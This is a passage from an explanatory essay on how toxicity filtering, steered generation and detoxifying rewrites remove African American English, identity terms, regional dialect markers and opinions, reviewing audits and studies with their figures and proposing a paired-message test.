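Grammar provides better evidence. Deas and colleagues used a second tool that detects 17 grammatical constructions of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were less frequent after the blocklist was applied, and sentences like "he running", the most common construction beforehand, fell sharply. Rappers' names can't explain these declines, so the blocklist probably did remove real AAE at a high rate. Some of that AAE was song lyrics, since about 15% of the labelled pages overlapped with hip hop lyrics before filtering and 12% did afterward.

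Restoring the deleted pages wouldn't give a model much AAE to learn from. Pages labelled AAE made up only 0.11% of the corpus without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. Much of what remained also represented the dialect poorly. The readers thought 51% of the C4 pages with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating AAE to sell things.

### What newer audits of filters show

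Some recent developers use classifiers instead of word lists. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports scoring documents in nine languages for toxicity and dropping the highest-scoring 5% in each. A fixed quota removes the same share of a language's text regardless of how much of it is toxic.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages labelled AAE or WAE. Thirteen gave AAE pages lower scores on average, which makes removal more likely. This suggests that the problem goes beyond the blocklist, but average scores don't show how many pages the filters would remove. The test also relied on pages with a dialect probability of at least 80%, and the AAE readers had confirmed fewer than a third of the labels in that range.

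The evidence on identity is more mixed. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while Perspective API removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed was pornographic actor. Part of the gap between women and men therefore comes from removing sexual content, which a developer may want.

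A larger audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), seems more alarming. It tested four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers during use. The table shows how often five of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and sentences mentioning cisgender people.

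| System | Type | Transgender | Cisgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | Filter | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | Filter | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail | 38.1% | 21.5% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 48.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 68.3% | 43.6% |

The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, but the Dolma classifier didn't. Hatebase, a list of mainly racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often.

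These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They show that when any filter flagged a sentence about transgender people, the blocklist was especially likely to have flagged it too. That is weaker evidence of disproportionate removal than a finding that the blocklist would remove 77% of everything written about transgender people. The same selection affects the guardrails' figures. It may also help explain the audit's most extreme result, that the blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America. A batch of near-identical sexual advertisements could produce a figure like that.

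Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for the audit and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. They would have kept, for example, a sentence that praised two film characters, a drag queen and a young lesbian, and used a slur that some lesbians have reclaimed. However, Stranisci and colleagues chose the 500 sentences partly because the automated systems disagreed about them, so the students probably saw more doubtful cases than a random sample would contain.

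Quality filters may contribute more to the loss than toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, tested whether a small model's ability to predict each slang term was related to the scores its training-data filters gave sentences containing that term. The model was worse at predicting terms whose example sentences scored poorly for quality, but toxicity scores had no significant relationship with its performance. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on websites whose owners had described themselves. One widely used set of quality rules removed 42% of the pages by jewellery designers but only 16% of those by counsellors. The researchers deliberately didn't infer owners' race or gender, so the study can't show whether those filters also disadvantage AAE speakers.

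Filtering can also reduce social bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small models, dropping all toxic sentences (3.39% of the training data) significantly reduced the model's measured social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. Training on toxic text can therefore make a model prejudiced against the same groups whose harmless text a crude filter removes.

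### What steering does to AAE and identity terms

In steered generation, the loss shows up in how a model treats language it has already learned. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured it mainly with perplexity, which expresses how surprised a model is by a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of words or word pieces and p is the probability the model gives to each one after reading those before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words each time. The average inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is called the loss.

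Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification techniques to GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019. All four used a large collection of labelled online comments to determine what counts as toxic.

- **DAPT** (domain-adaptive pretraining) trains the model further on non-toxic comments so that it forgets toxic language.
- **PPLM** (plug and play language models) trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal activations. As the model writes, PPLM adjusts those activations to make the classifier's toxicity score fall.
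- **GeDi** uses a second, smaller model to estimate how likely the text is to stay non-toxic if a given word comes next. It multiplies the main model's probability for the word by that estimate raised to the power ω, so a larger ω means stronger steering.
- **Output filtering** generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

The first test used existing tweets that Perspective API had rated non-toxic. Some were pairs of an AAE original and a human-written WAE version, and another 1,000 mentioned minority identities. Steering GPT-2 with PPLM multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on the WAE tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. Both figures are relative to unsteered GPT-2 on the same tweets, so a difference in initial difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

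GeDi had the largest effect. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the WAE ones. As Xu and colleagues increased ω, the steering strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. The ratio is this large partly because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the difference in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0. Even so, a model with a ratio of 400 assigns AAE much lower probability than WAE. GeDi's default strength was higher still and made perplexity nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting for their main comparison.

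In the second test, Xu and colleagues gave the steered models the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2 and judged which was less toxic, more fluent, more on-topic and a better stylistic fit. Steering reduced toxicity but usually made the writing worse, and quality fell more for AAE on every measure. The difference was largest for staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often for AAE prompts as for WAE prompts.

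In one pair of prompts, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman and mentions being a virgin. PPLM continued the WAE version with "in order to get him to leave me alone", which fits the story, but continued the AAE version with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'". The AAE prompt also contained a reclaimed slur where the WAE prompt had "guy", so the difference could be due to the dialect, that one word, or both.

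### How much of this came from detoxification

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to biased toxicity labels, which lead the steering methods to treat AAE and identity terms as toxic. But the methods were trained on online comments and tested on tweets, so steering towards non-toxic comments may make a model worse at all tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the damage.

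The WAE tweets control for some of the difference between tweets and comments, but they would control for all of it only if AAE and WAE tweets were equally unlike the comments. If AAE is rarer in the comments, steering could push a model away from it even if every label were correct. Increasing ω doesn't show whether labeling errors or the rarity of AAE caused the gap, because it strengthens both effects. One way to separate them would be to train the model further on comments chosen without regard to toxicity and see how much of the gap still appears. An AAE speaker using the model would be worse off in either case, but labeling errors would call for better labels, while the rarity of AAE would call for more varied data.

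In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap without training on comments. They also studied steering, but their main evidence on minority language comes from filtering. They scored C4 pages with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. They used three thresholds, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages.

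Loss was higher for every group in the filtered models than in a model trained on all of C4, but it rose more for AAE tweets than for WAE tweets, which widened an existing gap. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had nearly the same loss for women and men (3.414 and 3.412), while the filtered models had higher loss for women than for men. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had lower loss than those about European Americans in the unfiltered model, but filtering raised their loss more than that of any other ethnic group.

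This makes biased toxicity scores a more likely cause, though the strictest filter also left much less training data. A model trained on a random 22% of the pages would show how much the smaller dataset mattered.

Human raters also found the filtered model's continuations of AAE tweets less toxic, with an average toxicity of 0.02 out of 1, down from 0.11. For WAE tweets, the average fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Perspective still scored the continuations of AAE tweets as more toxic than those of WAE tweets, but the human raters found no clear difference. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that Perspective scored as probably toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay", so lowering Perspective scores further might mostly have removed mentions of gay people.

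Welbl and colleagues warn that a small change in loss doesn't prove that little was lost. Suppose a filter checks a model's outputs and accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system's probability for any text is then at least ε times the original model's, so for a text of n words, the loss per word can rise by at most

−(1/n) ln ε.

With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.05. A filter could reject 99% of texts about actresses and barely affect the loss. Perplexity would barely change either, because it is the exponential of the loss. A large gap is good evidence of bias, but a small one needs checking against what the model writes.

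### What is known about today's models

Xu et al. and Welbl et al. tested models that are very small by current standards, and chatbots now get most of their safety training in other ways. Developers typically tune a model on human preferences, often with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between answers and then scores new answers. They may also add guardrails.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave GPT-5.5 and models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families the same reasoning problems in African American English (AAE) and standard American English, and all the families did worse in AAE. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Yang also found a difference in base models, which haven't yet had that training. If these models learned from an AAE text and its standard equivalent, the two texts would change them in less similar ways than two unrelated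 standard texts would.

The evidence on reward models depends on whether software or people wrote the AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, first on standard answers that software had converted into AAE. The models agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the converted answers, and all 17 scored those answers lower than the originals. On AAE that people had written, however, nine of the 17 significantly preferred the AAE version and only six preferred the white-aligned one. The software may have produced unnatural text, so the first result could partly reflect awkward wording. The second test was also limited, because the models scored the human-written texts without the prompt they normally need. Yang's tests also gave mixed results, with reward models favouring isolated AAE words but penalising full AAE answers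 on some tasks.

These studies don't establish whether safety training makes a current model worse at AAE or at discussing minority identities. Outsiders often can't check the filtering either. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the developers of GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, don't mention in their technical reports how they filtered harmful text. Some developers release a model's versions from before and after tuning, so researchers could repeat Xu and colleagues' tests on both, using tweets that AAE speakers had judged harmless. But the same tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To isolate the effect of safety training, a developer would have to tune the same base model twice, with and without the safety examples.

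## What rewriting removes from a writer's dialect, identity and opinion

Rewriting changes what one person seems to have said, while filtering and steering change how a model writes for everyone. This makes the loss from rewriting easier to measure, because anyone can compare the original with the rewrite. Few researchers have done this for dialect, identity or opinion in detoxification. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from studies in which people asked a language model to polish or correct a text, not to remove abuse.

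### A prompt that removes politics along with abuse

*Text Detoxification*, the 2025 study that trained rewriters with a reward, includes its prompts in an appendix. They list content the model should remove or neutralise, including insults, threats, hatred and "politically sensitive material". The same prompts require the rewrite to preserve "the original viewpoint and emotional tone". A model can't follow both instructions when the viewpoint is political.

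The longer version of the prompt adds five worked examples. In one, the writer accuses the Catholic Church of giving a warmer welcome to an "unrepentant, serial rapist" than to a married gay man. The sample rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people". It drops the comparison, the gay man and the name of the church. It is also arguably ruder, because it condemns the people in the church instead of criticising how the church treats people. The original contains no swearing, so a rewriter could have left it almost unchanged.

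Two of the other examples also lose content. One writer asks, in cruder words, why people vote for things that hurt them. The rewrite, "Why do people vote bad leaders", shifts the complaint from policies to politicians and loses the point that voters are harming themselves. Another writer addresses "bigots and native trashing racists" who have drawn "unproven conclusions about us". The rewrite begins "Before some racists go on a judging spree", which keeps the accusation of racism but removes "native" and "us", so a reader can no longer tell that the writer seems to belong to the group under attack.

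Five examples don't show how often a model will make such changes. Adding them to the prompt raised the average similarity between Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites and the source from 52.4 to 58.6 out of 100, excluding refusals, so they didn't make its rewrites looser overall. But the average doesn't show how the model changed political posts. Running the prompt on political complaints with and without the words "politically sensitive material" would be an easy way to test the effect of that phrase.

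### Arabic posts in four varieties

AraDetox provides direct evidence on a much larger scale, with 84,000 rewrites of 10,500 harmful posts. El-Haj had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite every post in four varieties of Arabic: Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written standard), Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian. The models were told to keep each post's meaning, target, stance, sentiment and purpose. Three native speakers then judged all eight rewrites of each of 300 posts.

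| Rewrites | Offence removed | Meaning kept | New content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modern Standard | 87.3% | 86.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, three dialects | 87.3–87.6% | 91.6–91.8% | 24.2–24.8% |
| Gemini, Modern Standard | 92.9% | 92.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini, three dialects | 91.9–92.4% | 89.4–91.7% | 13.8–17.5% |

Most rewrites kept the meaning, but GPT-5 lost meaning in about one in seven of its Modern Standard rewrites and added something to about one in four of its dialect rewrites. El-Haj suggests that the additions generally supplement the message without altering it, but they still attribute to writers things the writers didn't say. GPT-5's Modern Standard rewrites were also shorter than the originals (11.3 words on average against 13.2), while its dialect rewrites averaged about 16 words, which fits these losses and additions.

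These rates are probably better than a user would get from a single request, because El-Haj regenerated refusals, generic replies and outputs that substantially changed the meaning before the judges saw the dataset.

Classifiers rated rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic negative much less often than rewrites in dialect. Three sentiment classifiers rated 72–75% of the original posts negative, compared with 49–60% of the Modern Standard rewrites and 65–74% of the dialect rewrites. Removing insults inevitably makes posts less negative, but GPT-5 removed offence at almost the same rate in all four varieties, so this doesn't explain why its Modern Standard rewrites became so much less negative. Either the formal language weakened the writers' expression of anger, or the classifiers wrongly rate formal language as less negative. The gap appeared with classifiers built for dialect, for Modern Standard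 Arabic and for a mixture, so it isn't specific to one classifier.

To check the dialects, El-Haj compared the rewrites' vocabulary with collections of text in each variety. The Modern Standard and Egyptian rewrites were closest to their own collections, but GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine rewrites were closest to the Egyptian one. El-Haj attributes this partly to vocabulary that informal varieties share. The three judges spoke Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, but El-Haj didn't ask them whether the dialect sounded authentic.

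The study also doesn't measure whether the rewrites kept the writer's own dialect, because the prompt assigned a variety to each rewrite. The ten source datasets include collections of Tunisian, Levantine and Saudi posts, although El-Haj treats the Modern Standard rewrites as mostly staying within the variety of the source. None of the four output varieties is Tunisian, so a Tunisian writer would lose their dialect in all eight rewrites. Measuring that loss would require a dialect label for each source post and a prompt instructing the model to keep that dialect.

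### Politeness in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

The most detailed counts of dialect loss come from research on general rewriting. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, give the example "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", which is ordinary in Indian professional English. A language model turns it into "Please complete the task & respond promptly". The rewrite keeps the request but loses the deference that "kindly" conveys to many Indian readers.

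Navneet and colleagues listed 108 dialect markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Lexical markers are words and idioms such as "prepone" (to move something earlier). Pragmatic markers express politeness or social position, such as "kindly" or the Singaporean particle "lah". Syntactic markers are grammatical patterns such as "discuss about". Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrote 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts under three prompts, for a total of 22,350 rewrites. The erasure rate for a text is

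(M_original − M_output) / M_original,

where M is the number of markers. If a text has three markers and its rewrite has one, the rate is 2/3, or 0.67. The formula compares totals, so a rewrite that dropped "kindly" and inserted "lah" would count as having lost nothing.

When prompted for a "more professional & grammatically correct" text, the models erased 71.5% of pragmatic markers, 56.3% of syntactic ones and 37.1% of lexical ones. Some of these changes fit the prompt, since many editors would correct "discuss about". Replacing "kindly" is harder to justify, because the word is neither unprofessional nor ungrammatical. The models may treat "kindly" and "please" as interchangeable because the request is the same with either word.

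#### Why the study has two very different totals

The paper's main figure is an average erasure rate of 10.3% across all three prompts, but its counts by type of marker, which cover only the professional prompt, add up to 1,657 erasures out of a possible 3,120, or 53.1%. The difference in prompts explains little of the gap, because the average for the professional prompt alone was 11.6%.

The most likely explanation is that most texts contained no marker and counted as zeros in the average. The corpus has only 624 markers, or 0.42 per text. If 22% of the texts had markers and lost 53.1% of them, the average across all texts would be 0.22 × 53.1%, or about 11.7%, which is very close to the reported figure.

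The paper contradicts this explanation, stating that every text had at least one marker and that the average leaves out any text without one. But 624 markers can't cover 1,490 texts, and 539 of the texts are in American English, for which the list has no markers. The main statistical test also covers 7,450 rewrites, which is all 1,490 texts times five models. The 53.1% is therefore the better estimate of how often a marker disappeared under that prompt.

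#### Keeping markers but losing the message

Mistral-7B had the highest average erasure rate (20.5%) and the highest similarity to the source (0.857), while Qwen3-8B had the lowest of both (3.5% and 0.589). The other three models ranked in the same order on both measures, so the models that erased more markers also stayed closer to the source's meaning, at least by cosine similarity.

Navneet and colleagues call the trade-off between identity and clarity a myth, because erasure explained only 6.1% of the variation in similarity across individual rewrites. That is fair evidence that a rewrite can keep both. But Qwen3 had the lowest erasure rate and also kept meaning worst, so erasure rate alone doesn't show which model rewrites best. Qwen3 can't have kept the markers just by copying its inputs, since copies would have a similarity of 1. It may have added comments that repeated phrases from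 the source, in which case a word count would include markers that the rewrite itself had lost.

#### What reduced the erasure

Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" cut the average erasure rate by 29% compared with the professional prompt, from 11.6% to 8.2%, and similarity rose slightly. A neutral request to improve clarity and grammar cut it by 19%, so much of the benefit came from no longer asking for professional prose. If the same 29% cut applies to the 53.1% erasure rate, the models would still have erased about 38% of markers when asked to keep them.

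Navneet and colleagues also tried two technical methods. One tags the markers in the input and constrains the model to copy them. On 200 texts it reduced erasure by 47% and kept similarity within 2% of the baseline. The other generates five candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

similarity − 0.3 × erasure.

A candidate with a similarity of 0.86 that lost every marker would score 0.56, while one with a similarity of 0.80 that kept them all would score 0.80 and be chosen. Selecting candidates this way reduced erasure by 31%.

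Both methods could work in a detoxifier, though nobody seems to have tried this. Copying "kindly" is easy because toxicity classifiers are unlikely to flag it. Copying a marker that looks toxic, such as "his ass" for "him" in AAE, is harder because developers would have to identify the phrase as dialect beforehand and exempt it from the classifier.

A marker can also survive in form but lose its function. Navneet and colleagues report that this happened in 23% of cases when Mistral had the preservation prompt, up from 8%. In their example, however, "kindly" comes before the same request in both versions, so it is hard to see what changed. Speakers of these varieties could settle such cases, but none took part in a formal evaluation. Instead, the researchers compared their marker detection with existing annotated texts (91% agreement) and used a language model to judge whether rewrites had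 kept the markers (89% agreement with their own measures). The study therefore shows that words disappear but doesn't measure how much writers or readers mind.

### When different writers begin to sound alike

General rewriting can also reduce the differences between writers. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts. They report that rewriting reduces the variance of writing complexity by 21–50%, which means that texts by plain and elaborate writers become more similar in complexity.

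The two numbers come from different parts of the study. For most of the 880,000 texts, Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts over several years. The variance in complexity fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, but this doesn't prove that rewriting caused the decline. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform, and estimated AI use didn't significantly predict the change in local news.

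The 21–50% figure comes from an experiment with 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. Three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrote them using two main prompts, one to rephrase and one to fix syntax and grammar. This gave 12 combinations of model, prompt and text type. Variance fell in 11 of them, significantly in ten, but rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected abstracts.

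In a separate test, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess facts about authors from their original texts, then ran them on rewritten versions. For political affiliation, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.664 to 0.591. Random guessing would score 0.490, so rewriting removed about 42% of the classifiers' advantage over chance. For age group, it removed about 85%. The errors skewed toward mistaking Republicans for Democrats and younger writers for older ones.

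Part of the drop may have occurred because the classifiers were not trained on rewritten text. A classifier trained on rewrites might find signs of age or politics that these missed. Some writers would welcome the drop because it makes them harder to profile. But a writer who wants readers to recognise them as young or conservative loses something that barely affects an embedding score. In the same study, 87% of the rewrites had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their originals.

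Detoxification would probably remove some cues about the writer that polishing leaves in place. Sourati and colleagues found that swearing was still associated with the personality trait of openness after rewriting, but a detoxifier is designed to remove swearing and would delete most of it.

### Opinions that shift during editing

A model can change the opinion a writer expressed even when the user asks only for corrections. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America isn't ready. This edit drops "perhaps" and reverses the student's reason, which no longer supports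 the conclusion. The models also had an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes than a request for a grammar edit alone.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a language model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong view may have relied on it more.

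In July 2026, news articles such as *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that AI tools shift the opinions in social media posts while tidying them up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, the paper behind these reports, tested nine language models on 13 contested topics, instructing them to preserve each writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

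The study's main example is Gemma 3 12B, which improved tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. On average, it moved the tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Other models showed broadly similar patterns. The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, on the grounds that users would probably reject them, so the shifts are changes in strength, such as an opponent of feminism sounding milder or a supporter keener.

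Classifiers rather than people scored these opinions, and they could misclassify polished or enthusiastic prose as agreement. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the shift on atheism was in the opposite direction, and adding conservative viewpoints to the instructions weakened or even reversed the shift on abortion. Still, human ratings would better show how large the changes seem to readers.

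#### How small shifts could add up

The study also models what happens when people respond to one another's edited posts. Everyone starts with an opinion and repeatedly averages it with the opinions they see. Let λ be the weight people give to their original view, and let the AI turn an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls and m is how much of the writer's own opinion remains. If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and has balanced influence on others, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single edit multiplied by

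(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)].

Suppose the average opinion is 0.50, ν = 0.70, m = 0.80 and λ = 0.30. One round of editing moves the average by 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The multiplier is 0.70/0.44, or about 1.6, so the average eventually settles about 0.064 higher, at 0.564. In simulations on real networks, with shifts estimated from Gemma's edits of posts about abortion, the multiplier reached 8.9. That figure depends on the simulations' assumptions about how people influence one another, and nobody has observed such a change on a real platform.

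#### Why detoxification might shift opinions too

These models had no instruction to remove toxicity, so the results don't show how a detoxifier would affect opinions. A detoxifier could shift the opinions in a text even without any political leaning. Many toxic posts attack someone or something, and making the attack milder moves the opinion expressed towards the target's side. If one side of a debate swears more, detoxification would weaken its posts more.

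The wording of the prompt could add further bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* also examined a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers removed one of four guidelines, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Explaining a post is a different task from rewriting it, but the result is a good reason to test an instruction such as "remove politically sensitive material" before using it.

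To test directly whether detoxification changes a post's stance, researchers could take toxic posts whose stance people have already labelled, detoxify them, and have new readers judge the stance of each version without seeing the other. The fall in negative sentiment in AraDetox suggests that stance might shift too, but a post can become less negative and still take the same position just as strongly.

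### The missing test for AAE and identity terms

No published study appears to have measured how much African American English (AAE) or how many identity terms a detoxification rewriter removes. Park compared local edits with free rewrites, but warns that the results aren't a complete assessment of harm across communities or dialects. Xu and colleagues tested AAE and identity terms, but in steered generation, where there is no writer's message to preserve.

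Research on general language models gives reason to expect that rewriting will remove some of a writer's dialect. In an example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred the standard wording to the AAE of a real tweet, "But I ain't doing no dishes", though this measures preference rather than rewriting. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites experiments by Deas and colleagues in which models translating between AAE and mainstream English routinely failed to keep the meaning and tone of the AAE. It also cites 2025 research showing that African American users find AI writing tools alienating, both when the tools fail to recognise AAE and when they try to imitate it.

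A proper test would give a rewriter pairs of toxic messages that differ only in dialect. Here is an invented pair based on the tenant's post:

- **AAE:** "My landlord a lying bastard, and he ain't give back none of my deposit."
- **WAE:** "My landlord is a lying bastard, and he didn't give back any of my deposit."

A faithful rewrite of the AAE version would be "My landlord lied to me, and he ain't give back none of my deposit." It can't keep the dropped "is", because that dialect marker is part of the insult. So the test should count only markers outside the toxic phrase, which here are "ain't" and "none".

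The inputs could be partly modeled on those in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), which uses 20 pairs of short messages expressing confrontation or frustration. It creates the AAE versions by applying nine grammatical features to standard sentences, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns that AAE made this way understates the effects of real dialect. It would be better to start with messages by AAE speakers and have people fluent in both varieties write the WAE versions.

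People who know AAE well should then rate the toxicity of both versions, and only pairs with equal ratings should stay in the test. Otherwise, a rewriter might change the AAE messages more simply because they were more abusive. The classifier's scores shouldn't be used to match pairs, because the classifier's bias is one of the things the test is meant to detect.

WAE messages contain no AAE markers, so comparing the two versions requires a unit that both share. Each place where the versions differ can count as one slot, such as "ain't" in one and "didn't" in the other. The test then counts how often the rewriter changes the wording in each slot. It also counts how many harmless identity terms the rewriter removes, using pairs in which both versions contain the same term.

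As a control, the same model should also paraphrase the messages without being told to detoxify them. This shows how much dialect the model removes whenever it rewrites. The numbers below are invented. They cover 200 pairs with two slots each, and 100 of the pairs also contain a harmless identity term.

| Result | AAE version | WAE version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots changed when detoxifying | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 50 points |
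| Slots changed when paraphrasing | 180 of 400 (45%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | 37 points |
| Identity terms lost when detoxifying | 30 of 100 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 12 points |

With these results, the rewriter would change dialect slots six times as often in AAE as in WAE. Paraphrasing alone would produce a 37-point gap, so the instruction to detoxify would add only 13 points. The main remedy would be to stop the model from standardising people's English whenever it rewrites text. If paraphrasing produced only a 5-point gap, the toxicity instruction or classifier would be the more likely cause.

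The gap in identity terms would need more care because the messages come in pairs, and the evidence depends on the pairs in which only one version lost its term. If 12 pairs lost the term only in AAE and none lost it only in WAE, a gap that one-sided would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.0005). But the same totals could come from 25 pairs that lost it only in AAE and 13 that lost it only in WAE, which would be much weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.07). A real study would probably need more than 100 such pairs.

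Counting dialect markers can't establish whether a rewrite still sounds like its writer. A model could keep "ain't" and add three features of African American English (AAE) that the writer never used, and the slot count would miss the additions. The test should also record added markers and ask AAE speakers whether they would post the rewrite as their own. Testing reclaimed slurs requires a separate set of messages, with information about who is writing to whom.

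## When the loss is a wrong, and who should decide on a rewrite

A rewrite can lose part of a message without harming anyone. Suppose the tenant asks for a politer version of the post about the deposit and gets "My landlord lied to me and kept my whole deposit". The tenant wanted the swearing gone, and may accept sounding less angry to get a reply from the letting agency. The loss would harm the tenant if a platform published "I was a little disappointed about my deposit" under the tenant's name, or if the tenant only skimmed a draft and missed that the accusation of lying was gone.

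Writers may want different things from the same change. A whistleblower may want a rewrite that nobody can trace, but a columnist probably doesn't. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) looks at whether everyday AI rewriting weakens the habits of style that tell writers apart, and contrasts this with authorship obfuscation, in which people disguise their style on purpose. Some people also want help censoring themselves, and *DeMod* (2024) describes a ChatGPT-based tool that finds, explains and modifies toxic content in a user's own posts. Similarity metrics can't separate welcome losses from imposed ones, because they compare two texts without any record of what the writer agreed to.

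### The case that erasing dialect is a harm

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. For rewriters that remove dialect and identity terms, the argument could go like this:

1. People's wording carries part of their identity.
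2. Automated systems treat some groups' harmless wording as toxic more often than other groups'.
3. Members of those groups must therefore change how they write, or let a system change it for them, if they want others to hear them.
4. It is wrong to put this burden on people who haven't abused anyone.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Software can often identify the writer of an anonymous text from punctuation, sentence rhythm and small words such as "of" and "but". Wording also links people to groups. Blodgett and colleagues argue that African American English (AAE) can't be separated from its speakers, because beliefs about a dialect become beliefs about the people who speak it. In the United States, schools, landlords and courts have penalised people for speaking AAE.

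Good evidence supports the second premise for toxicity classifiers, and some evidence supports it for filtering and steered generation, but it remains an inference for detoxification rewriting.

On the third premise, Blodgett and colleagues describe three possible harms of classifiers over-flagging AAE. People may come to see the dialect more negatively, platforms may remove more of it and leave its speakers less room to use it, and speakers may have to change how they write to avoid both. Xu and colleagues add harms from steered generation. If a chatbot handles AAE poorly, its speakers may have to code-switch to WAE, and some may stop using the chatbot. A model that avoids identity terms could also make people feel ashamed of their identity. Their example is Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

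Xu and colleagues inferred these harms from how models behaved and didn't study the effects on users. The harms would also take a different form in rewriting. When an AAE speaker posts through an automatic rewriter, the software does the code-switching, which saves the speaker effort but takes away the choice of whether to code-switch.

The fourth premise is moral. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, such as unfairly denying someone a job or a loan, from representational harms, such as demeaning a group or failing to recognise that it exists. They hold that representational harms matter even when they cause no allocational harm. Someone who disagrees will want evidence of further damage, and research on detoxification rewriting has produced little so far. But treating a person's harmless writing as a fault to correct seems to be harm enough.

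### Three replies

One reply is that the same groups are often targets of abuse and benefit when it is removed. This is a strong reason to remove abuse, but not to change "ain't" to "didn't". Reclaimed slurs are a harder case because even a friendly use may hurt a stranger who reads it.

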